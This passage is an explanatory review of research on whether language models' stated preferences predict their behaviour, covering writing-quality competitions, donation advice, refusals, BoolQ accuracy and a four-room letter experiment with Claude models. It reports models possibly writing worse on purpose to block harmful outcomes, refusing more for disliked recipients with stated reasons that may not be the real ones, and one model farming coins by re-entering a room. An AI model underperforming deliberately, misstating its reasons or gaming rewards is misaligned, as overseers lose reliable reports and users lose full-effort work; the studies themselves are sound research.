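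Zhou and Ackerman favour the last explanation. They think the utilities describe how a language model answers questions about outcomes, not desires that motivate its behaviour. They conclude that preferences found through paired choices are not necessarily a safety concern, even when they look misaligned.

The language models may instead have doubted that anyone would fund the outcome. When a commenter suggested this, the researchers replied that the models rarely expressed such doubt in their written reasoning, and that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. One such outcome was funding for bioweapons designed to attack particular ethnic groups. If a language model wrote worse to stop that funding, it must have treated the promise as at least possibly real.

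But a mention of bioweapons might also make a language model more guarded because of its safety training, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real. Its texts would then get worse even if it wasn't trying to lose the competition. A researcher could separate these explanations by telling the language model that the sponsor will fund the harmful project if its text *loses*. A language model that was trying to prevent the harm would write better than usual, while one that was only guarded would still write worse.

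The fitted utilities also have no natural zero, so a low-utility outcome may still be better than nothing. Saving one person is good even if it ranks below saving a thousand. This can't fully explain the null result, because high-utility outcomes didn't improve on prompts with no promised outcome. But where zero falls may matter for the lowest-ranked outcomes. When the researchers sorted the pairs by the size of the utility gap, the high-utility texts won 57.3% of comparisons in the tenth with the largest gaps. They attribute this to worse writing for some low-utility policies, similar to the effect of the harmful outcomes. The language models' lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. The researchers observed this after the fact, and the overall trend was flat, but it suggests that very bad outcomes might affect the writing even if good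 ones don't.

Alternatively, language models may write at a fixed standard unless the prompt asks for something better. The data rule out a limit on ability but are consistent with a strong habit of giving every user similar work, which could hide a weak preference. The prompts may have reinforced this habit by telling the model not to mention the competition and to focus only on the task.

Writing quality may also be the wrong behaviour to examine. A preference could affect which option a language model recommends, whether it refuses, or how long it keeps trying, without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences might show up in settings they didn't test, and they didn't include the most advanced models. Their data therefore can't show whether preferences affect these other behaviours, but other studies have measured some of them.

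### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked each of five unnamed frontier models from two companies which it preferred in all 2,556 pairings of 72 possible recipients of donations. They converted the answers into Elo scores, using a chess rating system closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, and compared the scores with what each model did in separate conversations.

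All five models gave advice that closely matched their preferences. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference scores. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is still quite close to the original test, because asking which recipient deserves a donation resembles asking which one the model prefers. But the answers to such questions don't always match. In Jee and Shaw's study, language models often preferred different films from the ones they would recommend to a general audience. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

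Refusals are a more distinct behaviour. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational, so the preferences may not have caused the refusals. A controversial recipient, for example, might rank low and also trigger a model's training to stay neutral.

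They also tested whether the models performed better when a preferred recipient would benefit. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from a benchmark called BoolQ, and the user would donate the prize for correct answers to a named recipient. On the larger set of 9,427 questions:

- Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64.
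- One model showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction, which was statistically significant only on a second set of questions.
- Two models showed no clear relationship.

The correlation of 0.64 sounds large, but it describes a difference in accuracy between 88.9% and 89.5%, or about 64 questions.

Refusals on BoolQ were also mixed. One model refused more often when a recipient it ranked low would benefit, while another did the reverse. The first model was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating when the recipient was one it ranked low. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore not be what made it refuse.

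On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no significant effects of preference. They compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, which gave 400 attempts per group on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If the success rate was near 50% and the attempts were independent, the difference between the groups would have to reach about 7 percentage points to exceed two standard errors. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would almost certainly have gone undetected.

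Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences when a user needs a task done well. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which influence a ranking or a recommendation but have little effect on performance. They propose comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If that training suppresses preferences, then preferences should affect performance more in models that have had less of it.

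Persistence may be more sensitive than accuracy. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, language models kept going longer for some recipients than for others. This is the nearest thing to a counterexample to Zhou and Ackerman's result, but it shows that utilities predict persistence only if the models keep going longer for the recipients they rank higher.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test more like McFadden's. The researchers fitted preference models to language models' answers to questions, then used the fitted models to predict the language models' choices in the final round of several games. No rounds followed, so the predictions didn't depend on how far ahead the language models planned. The predicted and observed results differed most consistently in how much money the language model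 itself received. The differences for the language model's partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the language model.

### Free choice between four rooms

Researchers can also compare a language model's stated interests with what it does when nobody gives it a task. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

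For each model, the researchers built a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters addressed to the assistant. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move freely between them and read any number of letters.

In a second condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. In a third, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the critical room paid 20. The table shows the average number of letters read per session, first in the favourite room and then in the critical room.

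| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, stated interests predicted what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read, but not what Sonnet 3.7 read. Sonnet 3.7 took 26% of its letters from its favourite room, about what random choice would produce. Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room when coins favoured the critical one, while the other two models switched to the critical room when it paid most. Each model had only ten sessions per condition.

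This result is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Tagliabue and Dung studied preferences between activities, and a model that often brings up consciousness when asked an open question may show the same tendency when it chooses a letter. Zhou and Ackerman held the activity fixed and varied an outcome that would happen elsewhere, so a model had to connect that outcome with how well it wrote.

The costs are also hard to interpret. The models paid only to enter a room and could then read several letters, but Sonnet 4 failed to understand this. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. The coins had no use except to pay for entry, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them. We therefore can't tell how much a model gave up by paying 20 coins for its favourite letters. When the critical room gave the most coins,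 Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of it even after seeming to think no letters were left, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.
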